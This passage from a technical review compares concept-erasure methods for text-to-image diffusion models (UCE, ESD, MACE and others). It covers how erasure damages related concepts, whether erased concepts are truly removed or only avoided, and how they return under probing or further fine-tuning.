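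In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested different substitutes for ten targets, keeping the erasure method and its settings fixed. They too found that near-synonyms erased least and that concepts close to the target were damaged most. Unlike Bui's team, they found that distant, unrelated substitutes did the most harm. The best compromise was usually a sibling, which belongs to the same category as the target but lacks its defining features.

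When the erased concept is a dog breed, a sibling concept, such as another breed, is a sensible substitute. A sibling is harder to choose for violence or nudity, because a closely related concept may be nearly as unwelcome as the erased one.

*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that methods that edit only the target's area of the image can still weaken similar concepts, because limiting the area doesn't determine which meanings to preserve.

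### Still recognisable, but worse

A picture can contain the right object and still be badly drawn. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, measured both problems with EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts. It pairs each target with related concepts of four types:

- Similar-looking objects, such as a cat and a tiger
- Artists with similar styles, such as Van Gogh and Cézanne
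- Members of a shared category, such as a goldfish and a guppy
- Concepts that people often mention together, such as the sun and the moon

The table shows CLIP's results for five methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, in percent. Receler is another method that uses adversarial training.

| Method | Target objects that still appear | Similar objects kept | Similar artists kept | Paired concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
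| Unedited model | 86.5 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |

UCE preserved more of the related concepts than the other methods did, but the target still appeared in 42% of its pictures. Artistic styles were the most easily damaged. After Receler erased one artist, CLIP recognised similar artists only a third as often as before.

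To assess quality, the researchers used a model trained on people's ratings of generated images, which scores freedom from visible defects and appearance separately. After they erased "cat", the defect score for related animals (higher means fewer defects) fell from 87.7 to 72.4 with UCE, 73.5 with MACE and 74.6 with AdvUnlearn. UCE scored slightly lower than the others, even though it kept similar objects recognisable far more often. Typical faults included misplaced body parts, cropped objects and nonsensical text, which a test that only checks whether the picture contains a tiger would miss.

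A small user study supported these results. Eleven participants from the researchers' own institution compared pictures of non-target concepts made before and after an edit. They preferred the originals for overall quality and saw fewer distortions in them. Their preference for the originals over UCE's pictures was weaker when they judged how well a picture matched its label.

Adding similar concepts to the preservation list helped only partly. When "cat" was erased and tigers and panthers were preserved, images of those two animals improved but still had defects, and cats gradually reappeared as the list grew. Preserving unrelated concepts such as "house" and "boat" didn't prevent the defects. The average defect score (higher is better) was 71.9 when a concept was erased alone, 78.3 when it was erased with its synonyms, and 71.4 when it was erased with unrelated concepts.

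For methods that need a substitute, EraseBench used an empty prompt. Bui and colleagues' findings suggest that choosing a substitute carefully for each concept might have done less harm. Amara and colleagues tried two more specific substitutes, "Post-Impressionism" for Van Gogh and "Internet meme" for Grumpy Cat, and saw no consistent improvement. Neither is closely related to the concept it replaces in the way that worked for dog breeds, so this result is weak evidence against choosing substitutes carefully.

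### The best method depends on the target

*EMMA* extends these tests to 206 concepts, including celebrities, artistic styles, unsafe content and company logos. For each target, it measures how erasing the target affects random concepts and the five concepts most similar to it. The table shows part of the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, in percent. "Erased" means that a classifier didn't find the target when a prompt named it.

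| Method | Objects erased | Similar objects kept | Styles erased | Similar styles kept | Similar celebrities kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 5.7 | 94.5 | 32.2 | 68.7 | 82.2 |
| Concept Ablation | 16.5 | 94.2 | 86.4 | 27.7 | 87.2 |
| ESD | 89.7 | 74.6 | 98.3 | 20.0 | 68.6 |
| UCE | 82.6 | 86.0 | 95.3 | 30.2 | 81.4 |
| MACE | 98.6 | 79.4 | 96.4 | 58.1 | 89.5 |

Concept Ablation kept almost every similar object because it hardly erased anything. Among the methods that did erase objects, UCE preserved similar objects best. MACE erased most thoroughly and preserved styles and celebrities better than UCE did.

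*EMMA* ranks the methods differently from earlier tests. In the Imagenette test by Gandikota and colleagues, UCE erased more than ESD-u and did less damage, but in *EMMA*, ESD erased more objects than UCE. EraseBench had UCE well ahead of MACE on similar artists, while *EMMA* puts MACE far ahead. The order also changes with the wording of the prompt. When long descriptions replaced the names of objects, UCE had the highest erasure score, at 73.8%, followed by MACE at 70.5% and ESD at 61.7%.

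Much of this may depend on how each team set up the methods. *EMMA* redirected objects to an empty prompt for ESD, to a broader category such as "animal" for UCE, and to "sky" for MACE, so its ranking reflects the substitutes as well as the methods. Settings also affect the results, since Concept Ablation erased only 16.5% of objects in *EMMA* but 98.4% when Bui and colleagues ran it on Imagenette classes.

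The benchmark also tests whether erasing a concept changes how the model draws people, by comparing pictures for "a person" with pictures for "a man" and "a woman". After ESD, the neutral pictures moved closer to those of men, with the gender score rising from 0.005 to between 0.007 and 0.014, depending on the type of concept erased. *EMMA* describes ESD as increasing ethnic bias too, but in its own results those scores fell or stayed the same. The gender effect is also uncertain, because it appears when the pictures are compared using CLIP but not when they are compared by structural similarity.

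### What should evaluators measure?

An evaluation should start by defining what the edit is meant to erase, such as whether erasing "vehicle" should also erase cars. It can then report results separately for concepts the edit should remove, close neighbours, and unrelated concepts. A single average hides damage to close neighbours if most of the other concepts tested are unrelated. The test should also include prompts that combine the erased object with something else, and some concepts that the original model draws poorly, with the original model's score for each. Comparisons between methods would be more informative if every method that needs a substitute concept used the same one.

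Erasure and preservation scores need to be reported together, because a method that leaves the model unchanged would preserve every other concept without erasing anything. Image quality needs a separate measure, because a damaged image can still pass a recognition test.

All of these results rely on automatic judges, which may work less well on edited models. The *EMMA* researchers labelled pictures of four objects by hand and compared their labels with those of three judges. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the scores were as follows:

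| Judge | Unedited model | Edited models, average |
|---|---|---|
| ML-Decoder, an object classifier | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| CLIP | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| ShareGPT4V, a vision-language model | 1.00 | 0.37 |

The comparison exaggerates the effect of editing because the unedited model received only prompts that named the object, while the edited models also received indirect descriptions. Even so, it casts doubt on small differences between methods. If an edited model still drew wine glasses 65% of the time, but a judge recognised only 70% of them, the model would score about 46%.

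Classifiers with a fixed list of labels can also understate how often a model draws a concept successfully. In the UCE test, the classifier recognised only 15.6% of the original model's cassette players. Bui and colleagues found that "cassette player" was nearly always among the classifier's top five guesses but rarely came first, so the low score came mostly from the classifier confusing similar labels. *TILDE* (2026) avoids such classifiers, partly because they can fail on pictures in which a person would easily recognise the concept. It uses a vision-language model to check for the target concept and CLIP to check the rest of the prompt.

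Vision-language models also make mistakes. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) compared one model's labels with the majority verdict of human annotators on 328 pictures from tests of harmful concepts. The two matched 62.2% of the time when there were four labels, and 82.6% when "safe" and "partial" counted as one. Of the 211 pictures that people had called safe or partial, the model labelled 51 as neither. Labelling a sample of each edited model's pictures by hand would show how far to trust its scores, and whether the scoring is harsher on some methods than others.

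## Is an erased concept gone, or only out of reach?

The tests in the previous section use text prompts to request the erased concept from an edited model and count how often it appears. A low count shows that the edit suppresses the concept, but the model might still draw it if given another kind of cue, such as a half-finished picture.

Suppressing a concept may be enough for the operator of a website where people can only type prompts. If anyone can download and modify the model, it matters much more whether the model can still generate the concept.

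### What would count as removal?

Diffusion models always draw something, so a picture without the concept is weak evidence of removal. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one that built MACE) illustrates this with a random string of letters, which still produces a coherent picture. If an edited model draws a landscape in response to "church", it may have lost the ability to draw churches, or it may be treating the word like a random string, and the picture would look the same either way.

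Ideally, by one account, a model that has lost a concept would never generate it and would retain no knowledge of it. No set of tests can confirm that. If 48 pictures from one test contain no churches, the true rate for that test could still be as high as 6% (at 95% confidence), and the result is only weak evidence about whether the model can produce churches in other ways. Further training, for example, often brings erased concepts back, according to *Erased or Dormant?* (2025).

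"Under any circumstances" is also too strict if taken literally. Almost any image model will produce a church if it starts from a picture of one with only a trace of noise left, even if its training data included no churches. A good model might also generate a breed of dog that wasn't in its training data from a detailed description of the breed's ears and coat.

A fairer test compares the edited model with one that never learned the concept. Removal has succeeded if, when both models get the same help, the edited one draws the concept no better than the other. Neither of the two main studies in this section makes that comparison, which limits what can be concluded from their results.

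### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways an edit could stop a model from drawing churches. In avoidance, the model can still draw churches, but the prompt no longer guides it towards them. In destruction, the prompt still guides the model towards churches, but the model has become very unlikely to produce them. The published version of the paper defines destruction as lowering the concept's unconditional likelihood, or how often it would appear without a prompt.

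A standard rule of probability separates the two:

$$P(x \mid c) \propto P(x)\,P(c \mid x)$$

The factor P(x) is how likely the model is to generate picture x without a prompt, and P(c | x) is how well the picture fits prompt c. Avoidance changes P(c | x), while destruction changes P(x).

Suppose 1% of a model's unprompted pictures show churches and 2% show castles. The prompt "church" multiplies the likelihood of churches by 1,000, of castles by 20 and of everything else by 0.1. The shares are then rescaled to add up to 100%. Avoidance sets all three multipliers to 1. Destruction keeps the multipliers but cuts the unprompted share of churches from 1% to 0.001%. The table shows what the prompt "church" would then produce.

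| Picture | Original model | After avoidance | After destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 95% | 1% | 2% |
| Castle | 4% | 2% | 79% |
| Anything else | 1% | 97% | 19% |

Avoidance and destruction both nearly eliminate churches, so counting churches doesn't distinguish them. But after avoidance the prompt produces a wide variety of pictures, while after destruction it mostly produces the closest thing to a church that the model can still draw.

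The two mechanisms also lead to different predictions about other tests. If an edit only makes the model avoid a concept, the concept should return when the model gets help from something other than the prompt. If the edit destroys the model's ability to produce the concept, such help should be less likely to work. Destruction should also do more harm to related concepts. For example, erasing churches should harm images of castles, because both have walls, towers and windows.

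How a method works suggests whether to expect avoidance or destruction, but it takes experiments to find out. ESD reverses the prompt's effect and doesn't try to change what the model draws without a prompt. UCE, as Lu and colleagues used it, gives "church" the same output as an empty prompt. Both look like avoidance. Gradient ascent is the clearest candidate for destruction. It trains the model on pictures of the concept with the usual goal reversed, so that the model gets worse at predicting the noise added to them. But those pictures come with prompts, so the model could in principle learn to fail only when a prompt names the concept.

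### Why editing cross-attention should leave the ability intact

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the weights of edited models with those of the original. UCE and MACE had changed only the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers. ESD-x had changed all the matrices in those layers, and ESD-u had changed only other parts of the U-Net.

The key and value matrices receive only text, so other layers make the two sides of a tower match or sharpen a blurry arch into a window. UCE doesn't change those layers, which learned to do this from the training pictures. If a half-formed picture already looks like a church, they can use what is already in the picture instead of the word.

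UCE should also have little effect on unprompted pictures, so after an edit to "church", churches should appear in them about as often as before, as in avoidance. The program gets its unprompted estimate by running the U-Net with the embeddings of an empty prompt, and the edit changes the output for those embeddings only as far as they overlap with the embedding of "church".

This gives reason to expect that the ability survives, but doesn't prove it. Cross-attention also helps draw the picture, and a large enough change to it can damage every picture, as happened when Gandikota and colleagues erased 500 artists with UCE. An edit to the other layers, meanwhile, doesn't necessarily destroy the concept. ESD-u trains those layers, but only on prompts that name the concept, so they may learn to steer the image away from it when such a prompt influences them and to work normally otherwise.

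### Seven methods under the same tests

Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4: UCE, RECE, ESD-x, ESD-u, gradient ascent, Task Vector and STEREO. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, works out how the weights changed, and moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for inputs that still produce the concept and trains the model not to produce it from them.

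The researchers erased ten objects, such as churches and garbage trucks, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol, one at a time. They then ran several probes, which test for abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal. In partial completion, the original model runs the first five or ten of 50 steps and the edited model finishes the picture. The noise test adds extra random noise during generation, so that generation can depart further from its usual path. In the visual-context test, the edited model fills in a missing patch in a picture of the erased concept.

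The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on other objects, where higher is better. The table omits styles because the researchers measured those with CLIP scores.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Added noise | Missing patch | Unrelated objects |
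|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 69.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 69.1 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 68.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 68.5 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 63.8 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 66.8 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 61.7 | 52.2 |

With ordinary prompts, every method seems to have erased the objects almost completely. The methods differ more when the original model runs the first ten steps and the edited model finishes the picture. The erased object then appeared in 62.1% of pictures with UCE and 3.2% with gradient ascent, compared with 78.0% when the original model finished the pictures itself.

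Similarly, searches for inputs that bring the erased concept back generally succeeded far more often against UCE and ESD-x than against gradient ascent and STEREO.

Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The probes support this to different degrees.

**Partial completion** is the most informative of the three, but it gives the edited model a lot of help. After the original model's ten steps, the latent already contains the rough shape of a church, so some of the 62.1% may come from those steps and not from any information about churches left in the edited model.

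The differences between methods are easier to interpret, because every edited model received the same kind of help. General damage to the model can't explain why gradient ascent did so much better than UCE at erasing the object. Gradient ascent's accuracy on unrelated objects was about 30% lower than UCE's in relative terms. A loss of that size would have reduced UCE's 62.1% on the erased object to about 43%, far above gradient ascent's 3.2%. Gradient ascent therefore affected the erased object in particular, and the half-finished picture couldn't undo that effect.

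The order of the other methods also makes sense. After the UCE edit, "church" acts like an empty prompt, so the model in effect finishes the picture unprompted, and nothing steers it away from the half-formed church it was given. ESD was trained to steer away from the concept, which should make the church less likely to remain. The object returned somewhat less often with RECE, which repeats the UCE edit on what remains of the concept. But RECE changes the same matrices as UCE, so the layers that can recognise a half-formed church are still intact.

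STEREO's rate rose from 3.2% after five steps to 21.2% after ten. It seemed to erase concepts nearly as thoroughly as gradient ascent when tested with the searches it was designed to resist, but less thoroughly in a test that worked through the image.

**The noise test** is harder to interpret, because Lu and colleagues generated 24 versions of each picture and had CLIP pick the one closest to the erased concept. Repeated attempts raise the success rate even if the noise does nothing. If p is the chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

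$$1 - (1-p)^{24}$$

With UCE, the object appeared in 4.4% of pictures from ordinary prompts. If every attempt had that chance, 24 attempts would produce the object at least once for 66% of prompts. The noise test reached only 21.9%, perhaps because most of the 4.4% came from certain prompts. A fair comparison would also give each ordinary prompt 24 attempts.

Shi and colleagues repeated the noise test on a different set of methods and concepts. A single attempt succeeded 4% of the time on average, and the best of 24 attempts succeeded 39% of the time. The test shows that erased concepts can appear without any change to the prompt. It is weaker evidence about how easily they appear or whether the added noise was responsible.

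**The visual-context test** hardly distinguishes the methods, at least by classifier accuracy. The missing patch is a 225-pixel square in the middle of a 512-pixel-wide picture, about 19% of the area, and the classifier sees the whole picture, including the 81% that still shows the original object. It recognised the object 61.7% of the time even after gradient ascent, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model. Much of that accuracy must come from the parts of the object outside the patch.

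Lu and colleagues also computed CLIP scores for the patch alone, which avoids this problem. These ranged from 22.7 for STEREO to 26.9 for UCE, compared with 29.5 for the original model. ESD-u scored 23.9, below gradient ascent's 24.8, so this probe doesn't divide the methods into avoidance and destruction the way partial completion does. There is also no score for a patch of ordinary background, so it isn't clear how low a score must be to indicate that the concept is missing.

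The researchers also looked at what appears in place of the concept. They made edits of increasing strength with four methods and generated 25 pictures of each concept at each strength. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to settle on one alternative and moved steadily further from the original concept as the edit got stronger. ESD gave more varied pictures, and stronger edits changed them less and less. These results fit the predictions but aren't enough to identify the mechanism, because an edit that redirects "Grumpy Cat" to "cat" would also give a consistent replacement, even if the model could still draw Grumpy Cat. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can sometimes produce this pattern.

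### More thorough methods do more damage

The methods that protected other concepts best generally left the erased concept easiest to bring back. The four methods with the highest return rates after ten steps were also the only ones with an accuracy above 70% on unrelated objects. Across all seven methods, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.93.

A plausible reason for this trade-off is that a model draws churches with many of the same weights it uses for castles, houses and anything else with walls. An edit that removes every trace of churches would therefore have to change how the model draws those other things too.

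*Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) makes a similar argument mathematically. It treats complete erasure as reducing the mutual information between the concept and the pictures to zero, so that the pictures reveal nothing about the concept. It argues that because a model has limited capacity, reaching zero requires changing weights that other prompts also use. The resulting damage to other prompts should be greatest when the erased concept is entangled, because entangled concepts share the most with others. This explains why some damage is likely, but it doesn't predict how much will occur in a particular model.

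The trade-off is steeper for some methods than for others. After ten steps, the object returned less often with Task Vector (6.1%) than with STEREO (21.2%), and Task Vector also did better on unrelated objects (60.4% compared with 52.8%). *AEGIS* describes earlier work as typically improving either robustness or the preservation of unrelated concepts at the expense of the other, and proposes a method to improve both.

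The settings also affect the comparison. Lu and colleagues ran gradient ascent for 60 steps on most concepts but only 10 on English springers and garbage trucks. They kept training short because longer training damages the whole model. Milder gradient ascent might have done less damage and left more of the concept intact, as ESD did at a lower strength.

The damage may also be larger than the table shows, because the researchers counted only the other objects on their list as "unrelated", and side effects were much larger on the broader SEE benchmark.

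The acceptable amount of damage depends on why someone wants the concept erased. A small loss of quality may be acceptable if it makes illegal content very hard to recover. The same loss would be harder to justify for erasing a single artist's style on a service that only accepts prompts.

### Restoring the concept from inside the model

Shi and colleagues' SAE-Audit adds a direction to the edited model's internal activations, without changing the prompt or the weights, and checks whether the erased concept comes back.

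To find the direction, the researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog on the same city sidewalk, and record how the original model's activations differ. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that SAeUron uses to erase concepts, breaks these differences down into features. The researchers select 30 features that respond to the concept in the original model and respond less after the edit, and combine them into one direction. They use the same direction for every test picture, including scenes that were not used to build it.

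For comparison, the researchers also add a random direction, which applies the same values to other features. If any large disturbance could bring back the cat, this one should too.

The study covers six methods and 13 concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The concepts are four objects, four artistic styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity. The methods are UCE, ESD-x, ESD-u, MACE, SPEED and SDErasure, which changed only cross-attention in this study. The researchers kept only combinations of prompt and seed for which the original model drew the concept and the edited model didn't.

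This excluded many pictures from the start, because in 21% of all the combinations tried, the edited model still drew the concept in response to an ordinary prompt. Of the 78 pairings of a method and a concept, 11 had too few usable pictures, mostly because the edit hadn't suppressed the concept well enough. That left 67 to audit.

The table shows how often, in percent, an automatic detector found the concept after the audit added its direction. The rate was zero in every case without the direction, and between 0 and 4% with random directions in the pairings shown. MACE had not suppressed Van Gogh's style well enough to audit.

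| Concept | Original model | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100 | 76 | 74 | 10 | 62 |
| Bicycle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fire hydrant | 100 | 92 | 69 | 18 | 56 |
| Spider-Man | 100 | 55 | 24 | 4 | 3 |
| Seurat's style | 84 | 78 | 94 | 55 | 91 |
| Van Gogh's style | 68 | 15 | 12 | 0 | – |
| Monet's style | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shi and colleagues count a concept as recovered if its direction beats the random one by at least 20 percentage points and passes a statistical test. By this standard, the concept was recovered in 40 of the 67 pairings, including 26 of the 28 that involved objects or nudity but only 14 of the 39 that involved styles or copyrighted material.

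The results partly fit the argument about cross-attention. Nine of the 13 concepts recovered after UCE and eight after ESD-x, but only five after ESD-u, which changes the other layers. Still, bicycles came back every time after ESD-u, so editing those layers doesn't guarantee removal.

The researchers ran two versions of the audit for each pairing, and the high rates in the table reflect the better result. On its own, one version recovered 22 pairings and the other recovered 37. The researchers also made some design choices after seeing test results, and they describe this set of experiments as exploratory.

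They therefore repeated the cat test for UCE on new scenes, with all settings fixed in advance. The direction restored the cat in 7 of 48 pictures (15%), while the random direction restored none. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is below the 20-point threshold for recovery. The new test was harder because the researchers kept every picture, including those for which the original model had failed. The detector found cats in only 21 of the original model's 48 pictures, so the direction restored about a third of the original rate, compared with 76% in the first test.

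The detector can also overcount recoveries. Some pictures contained cat fur but no cat. The recovered bicycles were often repeated frames that filled the picture and displaced the person who was supposed to be there. With Seurat, the detector mostly responded to dots of paint. When the researchers added the option "a pointillist painting", the recovery rate after UCE fell from 78% to 22%, while the rate for the original model's pictures stayed at 89%.

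Human judgments were more favourable for cats. Three raters checked a sample of pictures made after the UCE edit for a cat in the scene the prompt described. They accepted 10 of 20 pictures made with the cat direction and 1 of 20 made with a random direction.

The zeros for Monet don't show that his style is gone. The researchers also tried a simpler direction that didn't rely on a small set of features. After the ESD-u edit, this direction brought back Monet's style in 88% of pictures, according to the detector, though mostly as brushwork without the composition. A failed audit rules out only the directions and settings that someone has tried, and Shi and colleagues say it should never count as proof that the concept is gone.

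### How much does the direction itself supply?

Shi and colleagues point out that SAE-Audit's autoencoder and the direction it adds both carry information about the target from the original model. If a cat appears after the audit adds the "cat" direction, it may therefore come partly from that direction rather than entirely from what the edited model retained.

One of their checks showed that the cat direction could put cats in pictures when the prompt didn't ask for them. Using an early version of the audit, they added the direction to a model from which ESD-x had erased cats, and asked for pictures of dogs. Cats appeared in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 2 without the direction and 3 with a random one.

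However, the direction is the same at every position in the picture and at every step, so it can't specify where a cat's ears or tail should go. If the result is a well-formed cat, the edited model must have arranged the parts itself. This is good evidence that the model kept some relevant ability, though that ability could be general knowledge of how four-legged animals look. The model has to contribute much less to produce a texture such as fur, so it matters a lot whether the detector has found a whole cat or only fur.

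The same question applies to Lu and colleagues' probes. Partial completion gives the edited model a rough picture of the object, and the visual-context test gives it most of a finished picture. The published version adds a probe that guides the edited model towards the concept using a small classifier trained to recognise it, which also brings in knowledge of the concept from outside the model.

The most convincing control would be a model that never learned the concept. Researchers could train two models on the same data, except with all cats removed from one model's set. They could then erase cats from the model trained with them and run the same probes on both. Suppose cats returned in 62% of the edited model's pictures. If they also appeared in 60% of pictures from the model trained without cats, the probe itself would account for nearly all of the apparent recovery. If they appeared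 in only 5%, most of the 62% would reflect ability that the edit failed to remove.

Gradient ascent is an imperfect substitute for this control. Its 3.2% in the partial completion test shows that a half-finished picture doesn't force the object to return. But gradient ascent trains a model to generate the concept badly, which may leave it worse at the concept than a model that had never been trained on it, so the true baseline could be well above 3.2%.

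Training a full-size model without cats would be expensive, and it would be hard to find every cat in the background of billions of pictures. The text encoder would also have to be dealt with, since CLIP learned about cats separately. A small model and a rarer concept would make the experiment more manageable. SAE-Audit has another difficulty, because an internal direction from one network may mean nothing in a network trained separately. The researchers could reduce this problem by training one model without cats for a while, then making two copies and adding cats to the training data of only one.

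An easier way to check for partial completion doesn't require a new model. Researchers could photograph an object that didn't exist when Stable Diffusion was trained, add about as much noise as remains after ten steps, and let the unedited model finish the picture. If the object came back clearly, the model must have relied mainly on the noisy photograph, so the high return rates for erased objects would be weaker evidence that the edited models retain those concepts. The evidence would be stronger if the new object usually turned into something more like the objects in the training data.

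## Does erasure last when the model is trained further?

People who download an open image model often train it further, for example so that it can draw their own dog. Some companies sell this as a service. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) warns that such training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new pictures are harmless and the user does not know the safeguards exist.

Most tests use one or more of three adaptation methods. DreamBooth teaches a model a new subject from a few pictures. LoRA, which MACE also uses, trains small additions to the model's existing weight matrices. Custom Diffusion ties a new concept to words by updating only a small part of the network.

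### Concepts that come back

*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first systematic studies of this question. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the edited models on pictures of other things. Besides UCE, MACE and ESD, they tested SDD, EraseDiff, Scissorhands and SalUn, which all erase by further training. The table shows the percentage of images in which an automatic judge found the erased concept before and after the new training. The three objects were automobiles, ships and birds.

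| Method | 100 celebrities | Three objects | Iron Man | Unsafe themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 0 → 0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 35.5 | 0 → 10.0 | – |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 0 → 36.7 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| Scissorhands | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 0 → 13.3 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
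| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 0 → 10.0 | 84.0 → 87.2 |

Suriyakumar and colleagues use the term "concept resurgence" for the return of an erased concept after further training. With several methods the concepts came back almost completely, while UCE barely changed. Some of these results are weak evidence of whether erasure lasts, though. UCE was stable on unsafe themes, but about 65% of its pictures were already unsafe before the further training. SalUn had hardly erased the objects in the first place, and the Iron Man test used only five prompts.

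Some of the new training data was arguably related to the erased concepts, although the researchers describe it as unrelated. After erasing celebrities, they trained on ten other celebrities, and after erasing Iron Man, they trained on characters such as Gandalf and Simba. The object data were less closely related and included trout, roses and lobsters.

An erased concept can also return when the prompt doesn't mention it. In one example, MACE had erased automobiles and four other objects, and after further training the prompt "A photo of an airplane" produced an automobile. This happened for less than 1% of 2,000 prompts for every method, and never for EraseDiff, Scissorhands and SalUn. There is no comparison with the unedited model, which may also occasionally put a car next to an airplane.

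Not every test finds a collapse. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, took 11 methods for suppressing unsafe content and trained the edited models on harmless data. They report frequent breakdowns, but their robustness score suggests much smaller changes:

$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

Here Δ is the change in the harmfulness rate, which is on a scale from 0 to 100 in the paper's other formulas. A score of 0.5 means no change. After training on ordinary captioned photographs, seven of the 11 methods scored above 0.5, so their models became slightly safer. The lowest score, 0.149, corresponds to a rise of only 1.7 percentage points. Training with captions in other languages reduced safety more, with six methods averaging below 0.5, but even the worst single result, 0.042 for Hindi, corresponds to a rise of about 3 points. RECE and UCE scored highest on the ordinary photographs, which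 fits UCE's good results in "Unstable Unlearning".

### Why some edits last longer

Suriyakumar and colleagues think UCE lasts because it directly changes what the concept's name maps to. MACE, which relies on trained adapters for the name itself, lasted less well than UCE but better than most of the trained edits. To check whether the later training had missed the layers UCE changed, the researchers trained all the weights in one test and only the cross-attention layers in another. Erased celebrities still appeared less than 1% of the time.

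The choice of layers seems to matter for trained edits as well. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) found that further training brought back Van Gogh's style after ESD-u but not after ESD-x. They attribute this to ESD-u changing the same weights that ordinary further training changes, which makes the edit easy to reverse. However, golf balls came back after both edits, but later with ESD-x.

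A small calculation, not taken from these papers, suggests another reason. In the earlier two-dimensional UCE example, TIME moved the edited embedding's output from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and also disturbed a neighbour, (0.6, 0.8). If the model is then trained on good pictures of the neighbour, the smallest change to the matrix that repairs the neighbour's output also moves the edited embedding's output to (0.68, 0.32), which undoes 36% of the edit. UCE left this neighbour undisturbed, so the training has nothing to repair and the edit stays intact.

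Under TIME, if a neighbouring concept's embedding overlaps with the edited one by a fraction μ, repairing that neighbour undoes μ² of the edit. An overlap of 0.6 undoes 36% of it, and 0.1 undoes 1%. Real training changes many layers and uses many pictures, so these figures don't predict how often a concept will return. But they show how an edit that damages other concepts could be easier to undo by accident, and why closely related concepts should matter most.

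Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a proof that also depends on overlap. In a simplified, linear diffusion model, they consider the part of the training gradient that falls in the erased directions C, and show that

$$\lVert P_C \nabla \mathcal{L}_t \rVert_F \ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

P_C picks out the erased directions, 1 − α_t is the amount of noise at step t, and γ measures how much the directions of the new training overlap with the erased ones. The proof assumes that the edit set the weights in the erased directions to zero, and concludes that further training will change those weights again.

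This doesn't explain much about real models. Under the same assumptions, the gradient is exactly −2√(1−α_t) P_C, which doesn't depend on γ. The added noise covers every direction, so the erased weights change regardless of what the new pictures show. If those pictures contain nothing in the erased directions, the model learns to remove anything there as noise, so the weights would change without bringing the concept back.

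### What does a concept's return show?

*Erased but Recoverable* proposes erasure persistence as a third criterion for judging an edit, alongside how well it suppresses the target and how well it preserves everything else. Its standard test uses DreamBooth to train the edited model on four pictures of one dog. After ESD erased guns, ordinary prompts for guns produced them 2% of the time, and the rate rose to 24% after the training on the dog.

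The model started drawing guns again after further training on four pictures of a dog. Those pictures can't teach a model what a gun looks like, so this is strong evidence that it had kept the ability. The test also avoids the main weakness of the probes in the previous section, which themselves supplied some information about the concept.

The evidence is weaker when the new data include things closely related to the erased concept, because the model may reconstruct the concept from them. *The Illusion of Unlearning* (2025) also reports that erased concepts return, but it trained models on ten concepts in sequence, and when the erased concept was golf balls, those ten included related objects. A model trained on images of small white balls may need to learn little more than the dimples to produce golf balls again.

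How closely two concepts are related may depend more on how they look than on their category. Aladawi and colleagues tried to protect ESD-u's erasure of golf balls with a short extra round of training that avoids changing the directions a chosen set of similar concepts uses. Golf balls took about twice as long to return when the set contained ping-pong balls, pearls and eggs as when it contained tennis balls and other sports balls. This comparison covers only one concept.

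The celebrity results fall in between. Training on pictures of ten other celebrities could help a damaged model draw convincing portraits again, but it couldn't teach the model Andrew Garfield's face. The share of recognisable pictures of the 100 erased people rose from 14% to 95%, so the model must already have contained most of what makes each person recognisable.

An erasure can also last without having removed much. UCE does well in most of these tests, although it did worst in the partial completion test described in the previous section. Training on dogs is unlikely to change what "church" maps to, even if the model can still draw churches.

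### Rehearsing the later training

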